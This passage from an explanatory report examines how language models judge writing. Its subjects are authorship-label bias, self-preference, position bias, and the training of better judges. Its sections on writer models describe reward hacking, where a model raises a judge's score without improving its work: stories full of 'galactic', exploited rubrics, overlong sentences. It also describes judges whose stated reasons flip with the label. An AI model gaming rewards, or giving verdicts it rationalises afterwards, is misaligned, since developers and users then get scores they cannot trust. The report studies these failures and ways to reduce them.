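In most of the tests so far, the judge read drafts without their authors' names. In everyday use, it often has a clue about who wrote a draft, such as a byline, a filename or a user's remark that one version came from ChatGPT. An attribution label is any such statement of authorship, true or false. Researchers measure its effect by changing the label while keeping the texts the same.

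### One anecdote in thirty styles

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a version in Cockney dialect and one that avoids the letter "e". They then had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in each of the 30 styles, following a one-line instruction such as to rewrite the story as a sonnet. For each pair, judges chose the text that better matched the named style.

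The judges were 556 people recruited online, nearly all with a university degree, and 13 models released by mid-2025. GPT-4, which wrote the AI-generated texts, was not one of the judges, so it could not favour its own work. Some judges saw the texts marked only "A" and "B". Others saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". A third group saw the same labels swapped.

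The table shows how often judges chose the model's text. The last three rows come from follow-up tests on models only.

| Judges and labels | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
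| 14 models as both writers and judges | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

The label effect is the rate for GPT-4's text with swapped labels minus the rate with true ones. It is 13.7 points for people (61.5 − 47.8) and 34.3 points for models (64.1 − 29.8). Differences in the prose cannot explain the effect, because the passages are identical in both conditions. Among the models, true labels lowered the rate by 19.6 points compared with no labels, and labelling GPT-4's text as human raised it by 14.7.

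All 13 models favoured the text labelled human, each more strongly than people did. Haverals and Martin conclude that models exaggerate a human prejudice. They suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people, and that the models' training data contains a lot of criticism of AI writing, but they tested neither explanation.

Some of the 34-point effect may reflect a sensible use of evidence, because Queneau invented these exercises and his name is a reason to expect a good example of the style. When the researchers removed his name and used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the effect fell by about a third, to 23.1 points. The paper calls the two effects comparable, but the drop suggests that fame or wording contributed. The remaining effect is still large, and it hardly shrank when the label described the machine as "award-winning". People never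 saw the plainer labels, so nobody knows whether models would still be 2.5 times as sensitive to them as people.

The last row of the table comes from a larger study in which GPT-4 joined the other 13 models and all 14 wrote their own versions of the 30 exercises. Each model then compared all 420 texts with Queneau's under all three conditions, giving 17,596 usable verdicts. The effect is therefore not peculiar to GPT-4's writing. It ranged from 70 points in favour of the human label to 7 points against it, depending on which model judged and which wrote.

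Swapping the labels reversed the verdict in 32.5% of these comparisons. The net shift was 25.8 points, so roughly 29% of verdicts must have moved towards the text newly labelled human and 3% away from it. About two-thirds of verdicts stayed the same, so the judges were still responding to the texts.

### Reasons that change with the label

The version without the letter "e" is the clearest case of a label outweighing the text, because anyone can check the rule. Queneau's translator never uses the letter, while GPT-4 uses it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's text 29% of the time with true labels and 64% of the time when the labels were swapped and it was presented as human. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People chose GPT-4's text less often when the labels were swapped, 18% of the time compared with 39% with true labels, though only about 30 people saw each condition.

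For the Cockney version, the share of models choosing GPT-4's text rose from 23% to 90% when the labels were swapped. Models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in Queneau's version as authentic when the labels were correct, but Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible" when they were swapped.

Haverals and Martin counted such reversals in 5,846 pairs of explanations. Three newer models coded the explanations after two researchers had tested the coding scheme. When a judge discussed vocabulary or dialect under both sets of labels, it reversed its judgement of which text was better in that respect 31% of the time. The rate was 30% for following a formal rule. For clarity it was only 9%, perhaps because some of Queneau's experiments are hard to read whoever is named as the author.

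The judges gave their verdict before explaining it, so the explanations may be justifications of a choice already made. At least one reason switched sides in 96% of the pairs where the verdict changed, and in about 1% of those where it did not. A user therefore cannot detect a label's influence by checking whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

### How a judge can like machine prose and mark down the label

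These results don't contradict the strong preference for machine-written text in blind tests such as Laurito and colleagues' test of product descriptions. Blind tests compare different texts without labels, whereas label tests keep the text the same and change only its label. A judge can therefore prefer the machine's prose and still rate it lower when it is labelled "AI".

Models usually chose GPT-4's sonnet even when told who had written it, but less often than when the sonnets were unlabelled. They chose it 87% of the time without labels, 74% with true labels, and 90% with the labels swapped.

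People's judgements can also change when they are told the source. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites earlier research in which participants preferred AI-written answers when the source was hidden, but preferred them less once they learned it. In Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues' *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, raters could not tell human from machine text in a blind test, yet strongly favoured whichever text was labelled "Human Generated".

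Without labels, models split almost evenly between Queneau and GPT-4, whereas other blind tests found a strong preference for machine-written text. One reason for the difference is that the even split is an average of very uneven results. Models never chose GPT-4's version of the story told with hesitation and chose its "feminine" version 3% of the time, but they chose its haiku 92% of the time and its "logical analysis" 95% of the time. These strong preferences happened to cancel out over the 30 styles tested, so a different selection of exercises could have produced a clear lean either way.

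The question also differed, because judges had to say which text matched a style rather than which was better written. Queneau often pushes a style much further than GPT-4 does. His hesitant narrator hesitates in nearly every sentence, so his version is the obvious match, and people chose GPT-4's only 3% of the time too. GPT-4's smooth prose was little help there, but it may have helped with the haiku, where Queneau's version is a bare string of words and GPT-4's reads more like an ordinary poem. People were nearly evenly divided on that pair.

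Queneau's writing is also harder to beat than a typical shop listing, and GPT-4 had only a short instruction to work from. The judges may have recognised his text too, especially since the prompt named him as the author of the original story. The near-even result is therefore weak evidence that models don't prefer machine prose, though it does show that any such preference is not strong enough to decide every comparison.

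### "Your own" and "another language model"

A label can also name the judge as the text's author. Chae and colleagues tested such labels on the sets of story ingredients described earlier. The same ten judges had shown no reliable self-preference on average when they scored those sets blind.

The labelled test used 40 pairs of sets for each judge. Each pair matched a set the judge had chosen itself with another model's set that it had scored almost identically when not told who chose them. The judge scored each set separately, sometimes with a note calling it "your own selection" and sometimes with one attributing it to "another language model". No label named a particular model, so a model's reputation could not affect the scores.

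| Who really chose the set | Average score with "your own" | Average score with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Judges scored a set about 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. The real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but their scores moved from their blind scores in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised sets labelled as its own by 0.30 points and lowered the others by 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 raised sets labelled as its own by 0.28 and left the others about the same. GPT-5.5 only lowered the sets labelled as another model's, by 0.34.

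The effect also appeared with full texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, another model rewrote them in a uniform style, and the judges scored them out of 10 with the same kinds of label attached. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

The label results suggest that a judge would probably score a text higher if it recognised the text as its own, so recognition could cause self-preference. They do not show that judges recognise their own texts without being told. In the blind test, these judges showed no preference for their own texts, which suggests that they could not, or did not, recognise them from the choice of ingredients alone.

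### A name in the filename

The labels in both experiments were hard to miss. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used a subtler label, the filename. He had three recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) score the writing in four of his unpublished documents from 0 to 10. The documents included an exam answer and part of a book. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Sergey.md" or "Document_from_Claude.md". Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, enough to detect very small differences.

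Compared with a neutral filename or "Sergey", a model's name in the filename lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points on average and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. These averages look small on a ten-point scale, but the effects on single documents were larger. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher with its own name in the filename than with a rival's, but scored the book excerpt 0.56 points lower. A user with one document therefore cannot tell in advance whether the name will raise or lower its score.

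Popov then repeated the test on 90 essays, reports and academic texts that the three companies' models had written. All three judges now gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points higher when the filename contained a person's name than when it contained a model's. The Queneau results went in the same direction. Only Gemini clearly favoured its own name, scoring its own texts 0.16 points higher under that name than under a rival's.

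These effects aren't directly comparable with the 23- and 34-point swings, which look much larger but come from forced choices. When two texts are nearly level, a tiny advantage can decide a forced choice but changes a score only slightly. The judges that gave scores were also newer, and the label they saw was less prominent. No experiment has separated these causes.

Label effects also depend on the kind of judgement. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both people and LLM judges trust content more when it is labelled as human-written. But *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels swayed people more than models in judging fallacies in arguments. This is the reverse of the result for literary style, so models are not always the more suggestible judges. An argument's logic may give a model a firmer basis for judgement than a passage's style does.

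### Hiding the author

It is best to remove every sign of authorship before asking a model to judge, including names in filenames and remarks such as "my draft" or "the AI version". Both texts need the same treatment, because in Popov's first test Claude gave higher scores to files with a rival model's name than to files with no name. The conversation itself also reveals authorship if the model has just written one of the drafts in it.

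Popov points out that a model's favourite words, punctuation and rhythm remain in a text after the author label is removed, and the attempts at disguise described earlier reduced self-preference only a little. When he used neutral filenames, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from the general pattern of scores, and Gemini scored its family's 0.55 points higher. Claude scored its family's 0.28 points lower. All three differences are larger than the average effect of adding a person's or a model's name to the same texts. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether a judge that guesses the author from the style reacts as it would to a label.

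When a writer asks a model to compare their own draft with a chatbot's, hiding who wrote each can favour the chatbot. In the Queneau experiment, true labels pushed the models towards the human text, an advantage it lost when the labels were removed. Keeping the labels would still not be a sound way to offset a preference for machine prose, because the size of their effect varies with the wording of the label, the judge and the text.

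## Can models be made better judges of prose?

Hiding the author's name does not change the kind of writing a model judge prefers. Several teams have tried to improve those preferences by training judges on professional edits or readers' votes, or by rewriting the judging criteria. A judge's errors matter most when it is used to train other models, because they affect how those models write.

### What a writer model learns from a flawed judge

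The simplest way to use a judge to improve a model's output is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n drafts and the judge picks one. If sixteen drafts are about equally good and the judge overrates ornament, it will pick the most ornate one.

When the drafts also differ in quality, the result depends on how much weight the judge gives to quality and to ornament. If its score is quality + 3 × ornament, and the two vary independently and by the same amount, the draft it picks will on average be 1.7 standard deviations more ornate than the average draft but only 0.6 better. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) A judge that scored only quality would pick a draft 1.8 standard deviations better than average.

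Training changes what a model writes, whereas selection only chooses among drafts it already writes. In one common method, the model writes sixteen stories for the same prompt, and a program subtracts the group's average score from each story's score. If the average is 5, the most ornate story, which scores 7, gets +2, and a plain story that scores 4 gets −1. Training then makes the model more likely to write stories like the first and less likely to write stories like the second. The next sixteen stories are slightly more ornate, and the cycle can repeat hundreds of times.

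In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained an open Qwen model to write stories, using one of LitBench's reward models as the judge. Over 200 training steps, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the work.

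The separate benchmark also uses a language model as its judge, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But no reader would want the same theme for every prompt. The reward model could not penalise the repetition because it scored each story separately.

Christoph Heilig, who found that GPT models gave high ratings to literary nonsense, has suggested that OpenAI optimised GPT-5 to write prose that other language models would rate highly, rather than prose that people would find coherent. This is a conjecture. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5's reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which means training on rewards, but rewards for prose can come from people as well as from models. The ratings that The Star reported fit Heilig's idea, but they would also make sense if GPT-5 had learned both its style and its standards from the same human ratings.

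Some developers train writing models on an LLM judge's verdicts. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) describes a small model trained this way, with verdicts of 1 or 0. The model reached "excellence rates" of 92% to 97% on three measures, ahead of several larger models, including GPT-4o. Such rates are convincing only if the final evaluation does not share the training judge's weaknesses.

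### Learning from professional edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their reward model on professionals' revisions of machine-written paragraphs. Each draft and revision had a quality score from 1 to 10.

If the draft scored 4 and the revision 7, the pair gives four training examples. Two show both paragraphs, once in each order, and the reward model has to pick the revision. The other two show one paragraph each, and the model has to predict its score. The team made 4,000 examples this way from 1,000 edited paragraphs. Its best judge was built on ModernBERT-Large, a small model designed to analyse text rather than write it.

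This judge scored 74.3% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, ten points more than o3, the best of the ordinary LLM judges. The table compares it with o3 and Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. Pangram isn't trained to judge quality, so the team counted the text it rated less machine-written as its choice.

| Set | What the judge compares | Edit-trained judge | Difference from o3, in points | Pangram |
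|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine texts | 99.8% | +32.1 | 100.0% |
| LAMP | Machine drafts and professional edits | 72.6% | +31.2 | 56.5% |
| Art or Artifice | New Yorker and machine-written stories | 80.6% | −4.8 | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Two human writers | 67.3% | −0.2 | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two chatbots' answers | 51.0% | −8.6 | 48.4% |
| Mean | | 74.3% | +10.0 | 65.0% |

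The whole gain over o3 comes from two sets, Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. A judge can get a perfect score on Synthetic Mirror by recognising machine prose alone, as Pangram did. The gain on LAMP is more useful, because untrained judges usually preferred the machine's draft to the professional's revision. But the LAMP pairs come from the same collection as the training examples, so they do not show how well the judge would handle other editors or kinds of writing.

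On Style Mimic, a better test of taste, the edit-trained judge did much better than chance but no better than o3. Seven other judges, which the team trained from Llama 3.1 70B on the same edits, scored only 36% to 54%. Training on edits to machine prose therefore does not reliably teach a model to compare two human writers.

Showing a judge a few examples in its prompt takes much less work than training it. Five examples raised GPT-4o's average by 13 points to 54.3% and its score on Style Mimic by 20 points to 67.3%, as high as the trained judge's. Its score on LAMP rose by less than three points, and adding more examples brought no further gain.

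The strongest evidence for the edit-trained judge comes from the test described earlier, in which nine professional writers ranked a machine-written draft and two machine-made revisions. Because all three versions came from machines, the judge could not succeed by telling human writing from machine writing. It agreed with the writers 66% of the time overall, and 72% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. In a separate test, the team applied professionals' edits to a draft one at a time, and each edit raised the judge's median score by about 0.2 points. The judge's training data contained no half-edited paragraphs, so it had learned to do more than recognise finished revisions.

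### Learning from readers' votes

Votes are much easier to collect than professional edits. Fein and colleagues used them to train judges on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, all older than the stories in their test. The best judge reached 78% accuracy, five points above the strongest untrained one. Small models gained much more, about 20 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Cleaning the data improved accuracy more than adding data did. When the team trained a small judge on 395,000 pairs without requiring the more popular story to be the newer one, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With about a million pairs that met this requirement but were not balanced for length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the judge strongly preferred longer stories. The much smaller cleaned set gave better results than either.

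However, a judge's accuracy on existing stories is poor protection against reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues' writing model learned its "galactic" habit from one of these judges with 78% accuracy. The Reddit stories used to test a judge were not written to exploit it, but a model in training produces thousands of new stories, and training reinforces whatever raises the score.

Baldo and colleagues tried to correct the judge during training. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 of the writer's latest stories with their scores, looked for bad habits that the judge seemed to reward, and could propose one new penalty. A third model then checked every new story against the current list of penalties, and each penalty that applied took 0.5 off the judge's score.

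With these penalties, the writer's score on the separate benchmark peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them. The reward model gave these stories lower scores than the hacked ones, as one would expect if the penalties had removed features it overrated. But the method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several stories, and it depends on another language model to identify the habit as bad.

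The team also tested whether better training data would make the penalties unnecessary. They used a model that writes replies to counselling patients, along with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. They retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits they had found. Its accuracy on a standard test rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the writing model still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits. Fixing a reward model's known weaknesses may therefore leave many others that a writing model can exploit.

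### Rubrics learned from expert prose

*Aligning Autoresearch*, the Meta study in which judges preferred machine-written sections of research papers to the originals, changed only the judge's rubric. The researchers searched for a rubric that would make the judge score expert prose above a model's. They assumed that the published expert text should win, so they needed no new human ratings.

The search repeats four steps:

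1. Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's model, reads a paper with one section missing. Following a general prompt, it writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria for that section.
2. Muse Spark scores the human section and a machine-written one from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program takes the weighted average and lowers it if the section is much too long or too short.
3. The program subtracts the machine's score from the human's and averages the difference over 32 training sections. This is the gap.
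4. Another model, Kimi K2.6, sees the current prompt, the gap and brief notes on each section, starting with those where the human lost most heavily. It then rewrites the prompt to widen the gap.

Kimi had no access to the sections themselves or to any results from the 20 validation sections, which came from five other papers. On those 20, the gap between human and machine scores began at −4.2, became positive at the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth. Most of the change came from the machine's average score, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

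The new prompt gave the most weight, 35% to 40%, to whether a section kept to its purpose, instead of asking for a checklist of content. For example, an introduction should explain the gap in existing knowledge without describing the method in detail. The next criterion rewarded careful selection of material, and another rewarded economy. A single misplaced detail could limit a criterion's score to 5, and leaving out details that belonged elsewhere counted as a strength.

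Much of this advice is sensible, but some of the rules are too strict. The prompt penalises exact results in an abstract and any mention of the authors' own method in a related-work section, though many well-written papers include both. Such rules may have been kept because they separated the machine-written sections from the human-written ones in this particular sample.

A good rubric also needs a capable judge. The team repeated the search with passages of fiction and had four models apply the resulting rubric. GPT-5.6 scored the human passages 4.5 points higher than Muse Spark's on average, and two other models scored them more than 2 points higher. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored them 0.8 points lower.

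### Training a writer on the learned rubrics

The Meta team calls its full method RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics). The team used it to train Qwen3.5-27B to continue stories and to write sections of research papers and Wikipedia articles. For the story task, the model read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote about the next 300. The novels used to develop and test the rubrics were by Nobel and Pulitzer prize winners. The team preferred their less popular books and dropped passages that a model could recite.

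GPT-5.6 scores the texts in the next table using the learned rubrics, with the human text fixed at 10. For papers, the team searched for new rubrics three times, trained on the first two sets, and reported each model's lowest score across all three sets.

| Task | Qwen3.5-27B before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) |
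| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These scores favour the trained model because the other models were not trained on the rubrics. Blind comparisons by human readers are a fairer test. In these, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its story passages by 19 to 1. The paper sections came from the researchers' own publications, so they knew the subject well. They found that the untrained model squeezed a condensed version of the whole paper into each section and filled its stories with clichéd similes.

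The results are too lopsided to be luck, but the readers had designed the method, so they may have recognised the trained model's style even without labels. They also compared its writing only with that of the weak model it started from, so the test shows a large improvement over that model, but not that the writing approaches the human originals or beats Claude's.

### Quality or signs of authorship?

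A trained judge learns whatever separates the better texts from the worse ones in its examples. For example, *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on pairs of answers, one written to a full request and the other to the same request with some requirements removed. The judge was almost as good as people at ranking answers by how many requirements they met, scoring 94.6 against 95.7, where 100 is perfect. But an answer can meet every requirement in dull prose, so this skill is different from judging style.

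When people wrote all the better examples and models wrote all the worse ones, a judge can succeed by learning to tell the two kinds of author apart. If models rarely use semicolons, a rubric that rewards semicolons will favour people without measuring quality. The Meta team told Kimi to widen the gap for reasons of "genuine quality, not superficial tells", but the loop measured only the size of the gap.

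One of the team's checks suggests that the rubrics respond to writing quality. The rubrics scored human sections above GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for weak ones. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to grow with the quality of the paper. However, the team used Muse Spark's ratings to measure that quality, so the pattern may partly reflect what that model rates highly.

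Other results show that a writer can exploit the rubrics. After the first round of training on papers, Qwen's score on the first set of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the score of the human originals. Its score on the second set, which it had not yet trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. If both sets had measured the same general quality, the scores should have risen together. Training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4.

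The stories also changed in ways the rubric did not catch. The model averaged 13 words per sentence before training and 27 after, while human authors averaged 17. Its use of semicolons rose from 0.15 to 1.44 per 100 words, compared with 0.91 for the human authors. The model seems to have learned that literary prose has long, complex sentences, and then used them too much.

The team reduced this problem with a program that measured twelve features, including sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation, and lowered the reward when a story differed too much from the human passage. Average sentence length fell to 20 words and semicolons to 0.93 per 100 words, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Matching such counts prevents obvious excesses, but it also rewards a story for resembling a human text, whether or not it is well written.

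Judges trained on edits have a similar problem. For a later version of their judge, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 by writing students, all scored 7.5, to the training data. The new judge gave other paragraphs by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and gave models' paragraphs medians of 4.8 to 6.6. But the added paragraphs all had high scores because of who wrote them, so the judge could have learned to reward signs of human authorship.

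A stricter test would pair two texts by people, or two by models, and have expert readers choose the better one. The edit-trained judge has passed limited tests of both kinds. The Meta team has not reported such a test for its rubrics.

### Do rubrics remove self-preference?

Pombal and colleagues found that rubrics, which break a verdict into specific questions, only partly reduce a judge's favouritism towards its own answers. In tests with written instructions, judges using a rubric favoured their own answers about as much as judges giving a single overall score, but less than judges comparing two answers directly.

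Self-preference also depends on the criteria. For medical answers, the team used rubrics written by people and compared each judge with the majority verdict of five models. After allowing for general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that described a fault, so a judge was especially likely to overlook faults in its own answers. A rubric for prose would contain many criteria that concern communication or describe faults.

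A majority vote among five judges from different developers helped more. For code, it reduced GPT-5's self-preference ratio (1 means no bias) from about 20 to 4. For written instructions, the reductions were small and could have been due to chance. A vote cannot remove all the bias, partly because judges make some of the same mistakes. Even on requirements that every model had failed, the five judges tended to pass the same answers.

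### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Writing out the reasoning before an answer helps models with mathematics, but the evidence that it improves their judgements of prose is mixed. When Fein and colleagues trained judges to write an explanation before choosing a story, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Larger judges reached only 74%. The judges may have picked up poor reasons, because they learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which was only 70% accurate on these stories.

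The best reward model in *Beyond Correctness* reasons before it scores, which is some evidence that reasoning helps. But two much less accurate reward models also reason first, so reasoning alone cannot explain the best model's success.

Explanations may be more useful for training a judge than as a step in judging. Chakrabarty and colleagues added explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the training examples of a Llama judge. Its benchmark score rose from 57.6% to 70.2% when it only read the explanations in training, and to 67.3% when it was also trained to write them. Neither version did better than chance at comparing texts by two human writers.

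The content of a judge's explanation may matter more than whether it gives one. In Fein and colleagues' test, verdicts were noticeably more accurate when the explanation discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. This is only a correlation, and the plot may be easier to discuss when one story is clearly better.

More reasoning does not seem to reduce self-preference either. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before checking whether answers followed instructions. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 at the lowest setting and 1.60 at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with more reasoning, but its self-preference ratio rose too, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The rise in the ratio could also be due to chance, but there is no sign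 that Claude became fairer to other models as it became more accurate.

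## How should a model be used to choose between two drafts?

Most people who ask a model to choose between two drafts cannot retrain it, but they can control how they ask and how they use its answer. The easiest problem to check for is position bias, where the order of the drafts affects the model's choice, because users can swap the drafts and see whether the choice changes.

### Showing each pair in both orders

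Position bias was large when models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, papers and films. Żatuchin found 27 sets of results that recorded how often the judge picked the text it saw first. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that ignored order would have picked the first text half the time. The actual rate ranged from 10.9% (GPT-3.5 on film summaries) to 92.3% (Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions). In the median set, the judge picked the same position in both orders for 40% of pairs, so the order determined which text it chose. The bias could also change between runs. GPT-3.5 picked the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison that day.

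Those models are old, but newer ones still change their verdicts when the order is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of the two summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports lower rates, 12% to 15%, for models from the Chinese company MiniMax on pairs where one answer was known to be better. The direction of the bias also varies. When order decided the verdict in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always chose the second text.

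A judge's average preference for the first or second text can hide position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the first answer 50% of the time, to within 0.2 percentage points. A judge would also score 50% if it picked the first text in both orders on 20 pairs and the second text in both orders on 20 others. It is better to count the pairs on which the verdict flips when the drafts are swapped.

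Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs of drafts, each with one by a person and one by a chatbot. It reads every pair in both orders and changes its choice on 40 of them. Those 40 pairs don't show which draft it prefers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the two verdicts on such a pair pick different drafts, so one is right and one is wrong however skilled the judge is. On the other 60 pairs, the judge picks the chatbot's draft 42 times, or 70% of the time.

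Many studies average the two orders instead, counting each flipped pair as half a win for each side. The chatbot then gets 42 + 20 = 62 wins out of 100. This stops the model's habit of favouring one position from looking like a preference for one side's drafts, but it pulls the result towards 50% because the flipped pairs add equally to both sides. The evidence is about as strong as before, because the chatbot's lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 12 while the margin of error falls from about 12 points to 7. Reporting 42 wins, 18 losses and 40 undecided pairs is clearer than either percentage.

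Some of the 60 consistent verdicts may also be due to chance. A judge that chose at random would pick the same text in both orders on about half the pairs and flip on the rest. Random inconsistency alone should not produce a flip rate above 50%, so Awuni and colleagues attribute a higher rate to the influence of order. Their Gemma judge flipped on 79% of pairs, as it would if it ignored the texts and picked the first one 88% of the time.

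With only two drafts, a flip means the model has given no usable verdict. A stable verdict is worth testing again, because *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges changed some verdicts between identical runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Scoring the drafts separately does not fully avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that, even for the least biased judge, the top answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases when the rubric used a fixed order instead of balanced orders.

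A verdict can also be stable and wrong. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, had a model judge 30 pairs of machine-written stories. When the stories swapped places, it kept the same preference about their quality 83% of the time, but it agreed with a human reader on only 40% of the pairs. (The human could also declare a tie, so chance agreement would be below 50%.)

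### Testing two models on each other's drafts

A crossed test can show whether two judges treat each other's writing differently. Suppose models X and Y each write a draft for every brief in a set, then both judge each pair of drafts in both orders. X picks its own draft in 70% of cases, and Y picks X's draft in 60%.

Both judges read the same drafts, so the ten-point gap must come from a difference between the judges. X may still be the better writer, which would explain why both judges usually pick its drafts.

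It still does not show which judge is biased. That depends on how often skilled readers would pick X's drafts:

| Skilled readers pick X's draft | X's excess support for its own drafts | Y's excess support for its own drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | −10 points |
| 60% | 10 points | 0 |
| 65% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 0 | 10 points |

The two excesses always add up to ten, so the test measures their total but not each judge's share. The gap could also have causes other than self-preference. X might favour long sentences whoever writes them, or Y might be worse at judging which draft is better, which would bring its choices closer to an even split.

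The gap could also be luck. If there are 100 pairs and the judges disagree on 30, a ten-point gap means X's draft gained from 20 of those disagreements and lost from 10. Thirty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

Adding models helps to separate a judge's preference for its own text from its general taste, and can be more useful than adding pairs of drafts. Żatuchin calculated that a test with five models and 200 choices for each combination of writer and judge would detect a five-point own-model premium 66% of the time. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 would increase that to 85%, but eight models with 200 choices per combination would do slightly better, at 86%. Even a large test of this kind would need human readers to show whether the models' shared taste is right.

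### How many pairs are enough?

A judge that agrees with skilled readers on 55% of pairs is slightly better than random guessing, but it takes a large test to show the difference. In 95% of tests with n pairs, random guessing scores within about 98/√n percentage points of 50%. With 100 pairs, that range is about 40% to 60%, which includes 55%.

The range shrinks to five points either side at 384 pairs. That is still too few, because a judge whose true rate is 55% would score lower than that in about half of all tests. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is

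n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

Here 1.96 sets a 5% risk of concluding that a judge has a real leaning when it is choosing at random, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real leaning. The same formula gives much smaller sample sizes for better judges.

| The judge's true agreement with readers | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 65% | about 85 |
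| 70% | about 47 |
| 75% | about 29 |

Someone testing a judge on 200 pairs of drafts would detect that it beats chance only about one time in four if it is right 55% of the time, but almost certainly if it is right 65% of the time. A judge that has to be tested on hundreds of pairs before any skill is detectable is of little use for choosing between two drafts anyway.

These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. If the pairs come from comparing 20 drafts with one another, each draft appears in 19 of them, so one unusual draft can affect many verdicts. The result should also be compared with how often people agree with each other. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), two human annotators agreed on the better story 77% to 85% of the time, depending on the pair of annotators. A model at 75% would be nearly as good as a second reader on those stories. Two competent drafts may be harder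 to tell apart, which would lower human agreement.

### A different judge, or several

A common precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the drafts, which avoids the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. They also found that when one judge in a panel shared a family with one of the two writers, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. If GPT wrote one draft and Claude wrote the other, a Gemini or Qwen judge is therefore a sensible choice.

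Using a judge model from a different developer helps much less when a person wrote one of the drafts, because models from different developers share a preference for machine prose. Hiding the authors' names stops the judge from being influenced by them, but doesn't remove this preference.

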